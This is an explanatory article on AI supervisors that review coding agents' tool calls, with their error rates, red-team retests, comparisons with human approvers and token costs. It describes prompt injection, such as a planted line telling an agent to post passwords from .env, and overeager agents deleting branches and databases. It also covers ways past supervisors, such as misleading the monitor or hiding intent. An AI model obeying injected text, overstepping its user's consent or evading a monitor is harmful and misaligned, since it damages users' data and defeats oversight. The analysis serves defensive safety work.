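# Using a second AI model to supervise an agent's tool calls: cost, delay, outages and prompt injection

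## How a second model supervises tool calls

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in repeated steps and acts through tools. If a user reports that a program is crashing, a coding agent opens the files, runs the program, changes a line and runs it again, whereas a chatbot replies with an explanation. The agent's model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the request. A tool call can fetch a web page, write a row to a database, or run the shell command `git status`, which lists the changed files in a software project.

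Most tool calls are harmless, but a few do irreversible damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, describes several examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help but went further than the user would have approved. An agent may also misjudge what a command will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it wrote the post.

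An agent may also fall for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. Suppose an agent opens a file to learn how to set up a project, and a line in that file tells it to post `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords, to a web address "for validation". If the agent obeys, it sends the passwords to whoever controls that address.

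The older safeguard is a person who approves each risky step. People tire of this and start approving without reading, and an agent that has to wait for them can't work overnight. A second model, the supervisor, can instead review the agent's tool calls and allow or block them. The agent and the supervisor can run on the same underlying model, provided that each has its own instructions and its own call to the model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separates the two jobs. The main agent has to finish the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The supervisor only has to judge whether a proposed action should run, and giving it a separate call makes its policy easier to test and improve.

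### The path of one tool call

A case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log shows when the supervisor gets involved. A user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent first lists them. A fixed rule can allow this command because it only reads, so the harness runs it and returns the list to the agent as text. The agent then picks out the names that fit a pattern and writes another tool call to delete those branches from the shared server.

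The harness holds this command back. If no fixed rule allows or blocks it, the harness sends the supervisor the command, a policy and a transcript, which is all or part of the session record. Here the transcript would include at least the user's sentence about old branches and the agent's earlier command to list them. How much more the supervisor should see is a security question, and the two systems described below differ on it.

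The policy is a set of written instructions on what to block. In auto mode, Anthropic's version of such a supervisor, the default policy has more than twenty block rules, including one against mass deletion of cloud storage. It also has a few narrow exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. The policy also describes which servers, storage and services count as the user's own. By default, only the code repository the agent is working in does, and everything else counts as external until the user or an administrator adds it. The supervisor checks the pending command against the block rules, then the exceptions, and then considers whether the user asked for this action.

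The supervisor blocks the command to delete the branches because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The harness does not run the command, and the agent receives a refusal instead of the command's output. Suppose the agent then proposes to delete two branches, by name, on the user's machine. If the supervisor allows that, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the agent goes on to its next step.

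Providers measure and bill the text a model reads and writes in tokens, which are often only part of a word. A "yes" can fit into one token, while a paragraph of reasoning takes a hundred or more. Auto mode saves tokens by reviewing calls in two stages. The supervisor is first told to give a one-token verdict and to block when in doubt. It then reasons at length only about the calls flagged in the first stage.

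Sending tool calls through a supervisor has four drawbacks. The tokens that the supervisor reads and writes cost money, on top of the agent's own. The tool call can't run until the supervisor returns a verdict, which delays an agent that needs the result. If the supervisor's provider has an outage, the harness gets no verdict and must either block the call or let it run unreviewed. The supervisor is also a model that reads text, so an attacker who gets words into its transcript can try to deceive it as well as the agent.

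### Rules, people and filters

A fixed rule checks a tool call against a pattern and gives the same answer every time. A rule that denies `git push`, the command that sends code to a server, blocks every push it matches, including those the user wanted. A supervisor can take the user's wishes into account. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, if a user types "don't push" into the conversation, the supervisor will block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the supervisor gets this instruction only from the transcript, which it rereads at each check, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

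Rules can also be too permissive. One that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python code. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass the supervisor.

A human approver may know things that are not in any transcript, and both companies still leave some decisions to people. In auto mode, an "ask" rule still prompts the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user approves which desktop applications the agent may operate. Claude Duet, an assistant that Anthropic introduced on 21 October 2026, uses both kinds of approval. According to Inc. Russia, the classifier that protects Claude Code checks Duet's actions, and the user must still agree before Duet sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything.

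Filters check what the agent reads. Auto mode has one, which Anthropic calls a probe. It scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. When a passage looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the passage on. It doesn't block any actions. In the example of the planted line about `.env`, the filter can detect the line when the agent opens the file. The supervisor can flag the upload later, when the agent proposes to send the passwords, without having seen the file.

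### How much to review, and when

General supervision means sending every request or tool call to the supervisor. Narrow supervision means sending only tool calls of a defined high-risk kind and letting fixed rules settle the rest. Claude Code's auto mode is a broad form of narrow supervision. According to its documentation, most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, skip the supervising classifier. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest general supervision, because both describe a classifier that reviews each tool call.

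Auto-review, OpenAI's system for Codex, covers fewer tool calls. It reviews a call only when the agent asks to go outside its sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the operating system that limits which files and networks a tool call can reach. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of a person who wants an agent to organise photographs. The person can let the agent's commands read and change files in the Pictures folder but block network access, so that no command can upload the pictures. Commands that stay within these limits run without review.

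A supervisor can review a tool call before or after it runs. If the review comes first, the call waits until the supervisor has decided. If the call runs first, the supervisor reads the record later, which avoids the delay but is too late to prevent the action. Auto mode and Auto-review both review calls before execution.

Auto mode adds a later check for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can give part of a job. The classifier first reviews the assignment, because inside the subagent an instruction from the main agent looks the same as one from the user. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads its full history of actions, in case a prompt injection compromised the subagent partway through. If something looks wrong, Claude Code still delivers the results, but puts a security warning before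 them.

### Auto mode and Auto-review since their release

According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026 and first offered it as a research preview to Team plan customers. The supervisor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. By late September it ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, with a few exceptions, regardless of which model the user had chosen for the agent.

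Anthropic has also changed what the agent sees after a block. Originally, the agent received the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. In newer versions, the agent in most sessions sees only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in place of a written reason. A user who disagrees can retry the blocked action with manual approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

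Some sessions have no user to ask, for example when a script starts the agent. In Anthropic's original design, the harness ended such a session once it reached the limit. The engineering post described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. Anthropic has since loosened this rule. According to the September documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. This lets a long job continue after a few mistaken blocks, but it also lets an unattended agent keep proposing calls.

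On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). It remained optional for Enterprise customers, Claude API users and users on outside cloud platforms (Help Net Security, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*, 2026). Anthropic planned to extend the default to those groups within about a month, but in late September its documentation still listed manual approval as their starting mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

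OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. The supervisor is a separate Codex agent, which at launch ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It reviews actions that Codex would otherwise have stopped to ask a person about, and turning it on does not change the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, the agent receives the supervisor's rationale after a denial, with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer route, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

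Codex stops the agent's work on the user's latest message after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action, but only that exact action and only for one retry. The supervisor reviews the retry too. It receives the user's approval but can still deny the action if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI also uses Auto-review as one of the protections around the persistent agents it runs in-house. Auto-review has changed since April. In a footnote to its August post, Anthropic says that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, and that this could change the results of a comparison run on Codex as it stood in mid-July. Figures for Auto-review from the spring and early summer of 2026 therefore describe an older version.

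## What the supervisor catches, misses and wrongly blocks

The benefit of a supervisor is the damage it prevents, and a single tool call can do a lot of damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the PocketOS production database and its backup in 2026. Blocking the right call would have prevented the entire loss in each case.

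Errors reduce this benefit. After a miss, the harmful call runs as if there were no supervisor. A false block stops work that the user wanted. Leaving aside tokens and waiting time, the average benefit of reviewing one call is

*h* × (1 − *m*) × *L* − (1 − *h*) × *f* × *B*

where *h* is the share of reviewed calls that are harmful, *m* is the miss rate, *f* is the false block rate, *L* is the loss when a harmful call runs, and *B* is the cost of a false block. In ordinary work *h* is very small, so almost every reviewed call is a chance to make a false block and very few are a chance to prevent harm. Even a modest false block rate can therefore cancel out a good catch rate.

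### Two stages and their error rates

Auto mode reviews tool calls in two stages to try to keep both misses and wrong blocks low. Both stages receive the same policy and transcript, and only the final instruction differs. The first stage is cautious, and any call it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons about the call and gives the final verdict.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions for its March 2026 engineering post. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outsider (exfiltration). Some posted sensitive data to a web address, others hid a password inside a link, and many were disguised.

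| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the real calls. The second stage cut that number to about 40, but it also let through some harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

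The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flags, and the supervisor blocks a call only if both stages flag it. The false block rates therefore multiply: *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂. A harmful call gets through if either stage clears it, so *m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂. Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage upheld only about 5% of the first stage's flags on harmless calls, and that it wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the exfiltration attempts that reached it.

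Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful call can do. If 1 reviewed call in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage removes about 81 false blocks and adds about 0.1 misses per 1,000 calls. The first stage alone is better only if a harmful call does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes one minute, a harmful call would have to waste more than about 13 hours. Most coding mistakes take less time than that to repair, but recovering from the loss of a production database can take far longer. For work on such a database, it would be reasonable to use the cautious first stage and let a person decide about the calls it flags.

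The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic nevertheless calls the 17% "the honest number", because these were real attempts by an agent that was trying to help.

### Misses caused by misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor had identified the dangerous action, whether a deletion, a change to infrastructure, or a force-push (a command that overwrites the history of code on a shared server). But it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the supervisor treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one. Anthropic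 tried rewording the supervisor's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Removing the user's messages from the transcript doesn't solve the problem either. When Anthropic showed the supervisor only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the supervisor perform worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic chose to show it the user's messages and the tool calls, so it has to infer consent from a few informal sentences.

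In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of judgment by keeping an action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, is allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after that authority is withdrawn. Each of their fifty scenarios has two allowed and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always blocks gets half of them wrong. They tested neither auto mode nor Auto-review, but two of their eight configurations judged all 160 test cases correctly. Models can evidently recognize consent when someone writes out the policy and the evidence in full, which users of coding agents seldom do.

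The same study shows that requiring two models to approve each request can block many lawful ones. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies, the open model Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. The researchers then added a second reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and let a request through only if both models allowed it. This removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. Auto mode blocks a call only if both of its stages object, so adding the second stage reduces wrong denials but increases wrong approvals.

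Jing and colleagues also found that a broken supervisor can have a high catch rate, so that rate means little without the false block rate. When they asked a smaller Qwen model for a structured verdict, it gave no usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases in every repeated run, and the harness blocked all of those calls. In an earlier run, this setup had blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but only 22 of the blocks were real denials. It had also let just 10 of the 80 lawful actions run.

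### OpenAI's figures and Apollo Research's retest

OpenAI's April 2026 figures for Auto-review cover both misses and false blocks, but the two were measured on different data. Trębacz and colleagues estimated false blocks from requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's own users had approved in March. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Its false block rate was therefore about 0.9% if the users were always right, and lower if some of the requests it denied were ones that users had wrongly approved without looking.

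In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so Auto-review had to judge only 720, and it denied 7. The approval rate over all 10,000 was 99.93%. Neither this rate nor the 99.1% can be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate, because Claude Code also sends ordinary shell commands to its classifier, while Auto-review receives only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

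OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so the team tested Auto-review mostly on synthetic ones. It denied 90.3% and missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents, but that test only required it to reject any one action in a whole session, which is easier than stopping the particular call that does the harm.

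The 9.7% is hard to compare with auto mode's 17% because Anthropic's misses came from real sessions. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts, so the test set can matter as much as the supervisor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. They add that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model can write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

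Auto mode has improved since March, according to a retest Anthropic reported in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

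That result includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes, so the attacks Apollo held back are a fairer test. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of what it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. If the earlier miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, so most of the gain carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic didn't publish a false block rate for the improved version alongside these results, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blocking more. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what counts as a user's authorisation as one of the problems developers of such monitors still have to solve.

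### Tests by outside researchers

Auto mode does much worse in tests of ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 of them. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old computing job for a certain ticket when other people have jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful ones.

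This is partly because 93 of these actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their results show how the supervisor performs in a hard situation, but give little indication of how often that situation arises.

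Auto mode missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when it described a wide group. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to large batches of changes and doesn't check whether the user is allowed to change each target, though they note that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. To check ownership, the classifier would often need the tool output that auto mode withholds from it. Auto mode was more cautious in riskier settings, such as production systems, but the added caution mostly blocked actions that should have been allowed. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

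Missing information also makes it harder for a supervisor to catch harm hidden inside a program. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly deletes or overwrites something important. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when a plain agent ran without any approval. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the harm rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

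These figures reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. The researchers ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and a non-Anthropic model as the agent. The runs without approval used a different harness. The researchers were also testing their own rival system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the supervisor what changed.

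Their most useful result comes from varying the information given to one supervisor model. When it saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it also saw the effects, harm fell to 7.8% and wrongful blocks to 1.0%. A stricter policy can't achieve this, because the text of a dangerous command looks identical to that of its harmless twin. Wu and colleagues caution that an attacker could write a program that detects the test run and does nothing harmful until it ends.

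*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) reports a smaller effect from its own checking system, tested with four models as agents. Reviewing tool calls before execution reduced unsafe runs from 10.6% to 7.7%, with 2.2% false blocks. The agents completed about 70% of their tasks with or without the check.

### Comparison with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off.

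To measure what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

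Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. That means both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110. Adding these testers as a second check on auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Fatigue was part of the reason testers approved so many dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

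The study shows that inattentive approval is a weak safeguard, but not how well a careful engineer would do. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode typically misses actions where it's unclear whether the user consented. Anthropic reported only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a supervisor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

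For its other comparison, in May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at a grade of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

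Here the users chose their own mode, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so users who follow this advice review manually where mistakes can do more damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if auto mode is no safer.

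Anthropic ran or commissioned all these comparisons and has a product to promote, just as OpenAI measured its own supervisor. *Overeager Coding Agents* similarly criticizes vendors' own tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for the study's flaws to explain easily. A supervisor is very probably better than a tired person clicking "approve". But even the March engineering post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully.

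### How false blocks add up

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If errors are independent and each reviewed call has a probability *f* of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one false block in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Over 100 calls at 0.4%, this is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. At the first stage's 8.5%, it is 99.99%, so practically every long task would be interrupted.

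Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one denial. At 0.4% per call, false blocks alone would produce that result in sessions with about 26 reviewed calls. Some of the denials were presumably correct, so Gusto's false block rate or its number of reviewed calls per session may be lower.

Because harmful calls are rare, most blocks can be mistaken even when the supervisor is accurate. Take 100,000 reviewed calls, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With a 17% miss rate, the supervisor blocks 83 of the 100 harmful calls. With a 0.4% false block rate, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of the 483 blocks are correct, which is about 17%. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.) The result depends heavily on how common harmful calls are:

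| Harmful calls | Correct blocks, both stages | Correct blocks, first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

The supervisor can be worth using even when most of its blocks are mistaken. In the middle row, reviewing with both stages reduces harmful calls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,900 of those that run. By the formula at the start of this section, that is worthwhile if a harmful call does more than about five times as much harm as a false block, ignoring tokens and delay. But a user who sees four or five mistaken blocks for every correct one may start overriding all of them.

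### What a false block costs

After a denial, the agent usually makes one more attempt, looking for another way to do the job. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in their snapshot, Codex found an acceptable alternative after four of seven denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three. When the agent stops to ask, the user has to return to the task, and an overnight job may wait until morning.

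Repeated blocks are more disruptive because both systems normally interrupt the agent after three in a row. In Codex, according to OpenAI, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Codex doesn't treat a timeout as a denial, and it tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex also has a limit of ten denials in the last fifty reviews, so old denials stop counting as new reviews come in. Auto mode's limit of twenty counts all denials in the session.

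If false blocks were independent of each other, they would rarely trigger these limits. At a 0.4% false block rate, auto mode would need about 5,000 reviewed calls to reach twenty false blocks, and about 16 million to produce three in a row. The first stage alone, at 8.5%, would reach twenty after about 235 calls, which is another reason not to rely on it by itself.

False blocks come in clusters because an agent often retries a variation of the call that was just blocked. Ji and colleagues saw this when auto mode blocked permitted restarts of production services and the agent then tried the commands one at a time. They measured a false block rate of 31.9%. At that rate, even if the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 44 harmless calls.

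The original auto mode ended unattended runs at the limit, so a few mistaken blocks could leave all the remaining work undone. Operators have to choose auto mode for these runs themselves because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a session started by a script with `claude -p` begins in manual mode.

Anthropic's later decision to let such runs continue gives a persistent agent more attempts at a harmful action. With a 17% miss rate and independent verdicts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 43% for three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and about 98% for twenty. Verdicts on similar calls are unlikely to be independent, so the true figures are probably lower.

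## What supervision costs in tokens and money

Providers set separate prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output). A supervisor uses mostly input tokens. It keeps no state between reviews, so the harness has to resend the whole policy each time, along with the transcript so far and the pending tool call. Anthropic's classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The provider counts all of this as input at every review.

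### The bill for one session

Suppose the fixed text, mainly the policy, is *b* tokens long, and each tool call adds *g* tokens to the transcript. At call number *k*, the supervisor reads *b* + *gk* tokens. If it reviews all *n* calls in a session, the total input is

*nb* + *g* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the session's length, because the supervisor reads the first call *n* times, the next one *n* − 1 times, and so on.

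Suppose a supervisor rereads the policy and the transcript so far each time it reviews a call. In a session of 50 calls, with a policy of 5,000 tokens and 500 new tokens per call, reviewing every call means reading 250,000 tokens of policy and 637,500 tokens of transcript, or 887,500 in total. The policy and the finished transcript together are only 30,000 tokens long. If the supervisor reviews only calls 10, 20, 30 and 40, it reads 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 tokens, or 70,000 in total.

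Claude Sonnet 5, the default model for auto mode's classifier, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. At those prices, the input costs $1.78 for 50 reviews and $0.14 for four. Fifty one-token verdicts add $0.0005.

The cost of supervision grows faster than the number of calls. In a 500-call session, the supervisor would read about 65 million tokens at a cost of $130, which is 73 times the cost for the 50-call session. In practice the cost grows more slowly, because Claude Code condenses long sessions and sends its classifier only part of the transcript.

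What goes into the transcript also greatly affects the bill. Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier for security reasons, which also saves money. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. If each call in the 50-call session returned that much text and the supervisor had to read it, the total would rise from 887,500 tokens to about 4.1 million, and the price would rise to $8.15.

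Reviewing a session after it ends is much cheaper because the supervisor can read it once, which takes 30,000 tokens and costs 6 cents. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which would lower the cost to 3 cents. Checks made while the agent waits for permission can't use this discount.

### Prompt caching

A model processes each token in a prompt using only the text up to that point. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of this computation. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored results, and the model processes only the text that follows.

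On Sonnet 5, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. Reading it back costs $0.20, a tenth of the ordinary price. Each read restarts the five-minute period at no extra charge.

Caching works well for a supervisor's prompts if the harness puts the policy first and the newest call last, because each review then begins with the text of the previous one. In the 50-call session, the provider stores 30,000 tokens once, for 7.5 cents, and the supervisor reads the other 857,500 from the cache, for about 17 cents.

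The table gives the input cost for this session, including prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for high-volume classification.

| | All 50 calls reviewed | Calls 10, 20, 30 and 40 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 887,500 | 70,000 |
| Sonnet 5, no caching | $1.78 | $0.14 |
| Sonnet 5, caching always works | $0.25 | $0.07 |
| Sonnet 5, caching always fails | $2.22 | $0.18 |
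| Haiku 5.5, no caching | $0.089 | $0.007 |
| Haiku 5.5, caching always works | $0.012 | $0.004 |

Caching weakens the financial case for reviewing only a few calls. Reviewing all 50 calls on Sonnet 5 costs nearly 13 times as much as reviewing four if nothing is cached. With caching, the ratio falls to about 3.4 and the difference is less than 18 cents per session. That may still matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day, but a single developer is likely to care more about the delay and the false blocks.

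Caching fails when reviews start more than five minutes apart. The time the model spends answering counts toward the five minutes. If the agent runs a ten-minute test suite, the provider has to process and store the entire prompt again at the next review. One such gap before the last call of the 50-call session would add about 7 cents to a 25-cent bill.

The cache is more likely to expire under narrow supervision because the reviews are further apart. In the example, reviews are ten calls apart, so the cache expires if the agent takes more than half a minute per call. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, which costs twice the ordinary input price to write. With it, the four reviews would cost about 11 cents, compared with 14 cents without caching.

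Changing the earlier text also raises the cost. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the cache requires an exact match, so the model must recompute everything after the change. If the policy began with the current time, every review would therefore be billed at full price. When Claude Code condenses a long session, it replaces the old transcript with a summary, and only the text before the summary can still come from the cache.

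For the same reason, sending less text can cost more. Suppose the harness sent the supervisor only the last ten calls. The total would fall from 887,500 tokens to 477,500. But after the tenth call, the start of the transcript would change at every review, so only the policy could be reused from the cache. The session would cost about 50 cents, twice as much as with the full transcript. The supervisor would also no longer see the user's original request, unless the harness kept those messages separately.

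Other limits depend on the model and how the harness builds the prompt. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists a 512-token minimum for caching text with Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 on Amazon Bedrock, which a long policy easily exceeds. In October 2025, Anthropic documented that the automatic search for a cached match went back only about 20 content blocks. If a harness sent each tool call as its own block and reviewed only every thirtieth call, the search could miss the cached text unless the developer marked more places to look.

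Haiku 5.5 also becomes five times as expensive once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including tokens read from the cache. In the example, this would happen at call 191. Sonnet 5 has no such price increase.

### The cost of two-stage review

With two-stage review, the expected cost of reviewing one call is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *f* is here the share of reviewed calls that the first stage flags. In auto mode, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and since almost all calls are harmless, *f* is close to that.

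In the 50-call session with caching, the first stage costs about half a cent per call on average. A second-stage review that writes 300 tokens of reasoning costs about two-thirds of a cent because, as Anthropic explains, it reads almost all of its prompt from the cache. Reviewing the whole session in two stages then costs about 27 cents, compared with about 40 cents if the supervisor reasoned about every call in a single stage.

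Without caching, this saving disappears. The model would have to read the prompt twice at full price for each flagged call, and reading the average prompt of 17,750 tokens costs 3.6 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for reasoning. Two stages would be cheaper than one only if the first stage flagged fewer than about 7.8% of calls. At 8.5%, reasoning about every call would be slightly cheaper. With caching, the break-even point is about 46%.

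A developer could also run the first stage on a cheaper model. If Haiku 5.5 screened the calls and Sonnet 5 read the flagged prompts at full price, the session would cost about 18 cents at the same flag rate. But a smaller model may flag more harmless calls or miss more harmful ones. Auto mode's error rates were measured with Sonnet 4.6 in both stages, so they don't show how well this combination would work.

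### Reusing earlier verdicts

Prompt caching makes each review cheaper, but the supervisor still has to run every time. A harness can store the verdict and reuse it when the same request is repeated, which avoids another review.

Since version 2.1.198, Claude Code has reused its classifier's verdicts on network access from the sandbox. When a command tries to connect to a network host and port, the verdict also covers later connections to the same host and port. An approval lasts until new content enters the conversation. A denial lasts for the rest of the turn in an interactive session, or for the rest of the run in a session started by a script. Claude Code discards all stored verdicts if the user changes the permission mode or the rules.

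The different lifetimes limit the damage from an outdated verdict. A host that was safe to contact while the agent was downloading a package may no longer be safe after the agent has read a file of passwords. An outdated approval could let the agent leak those passwords, which is worse than the delay from an outdated denial. But in an unattended session, one mistaken denial can block the agent from a host it needs for the rest of the run.

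*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) takes reuse much further. It supervises coding agents by checking system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A single tool call can produce thousands of system calls, and checking them lets AgentBouncer catch harm hidden inside the tool call. In one test, a tool described as a code patch checker also tried to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a file that holds the system's group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run.

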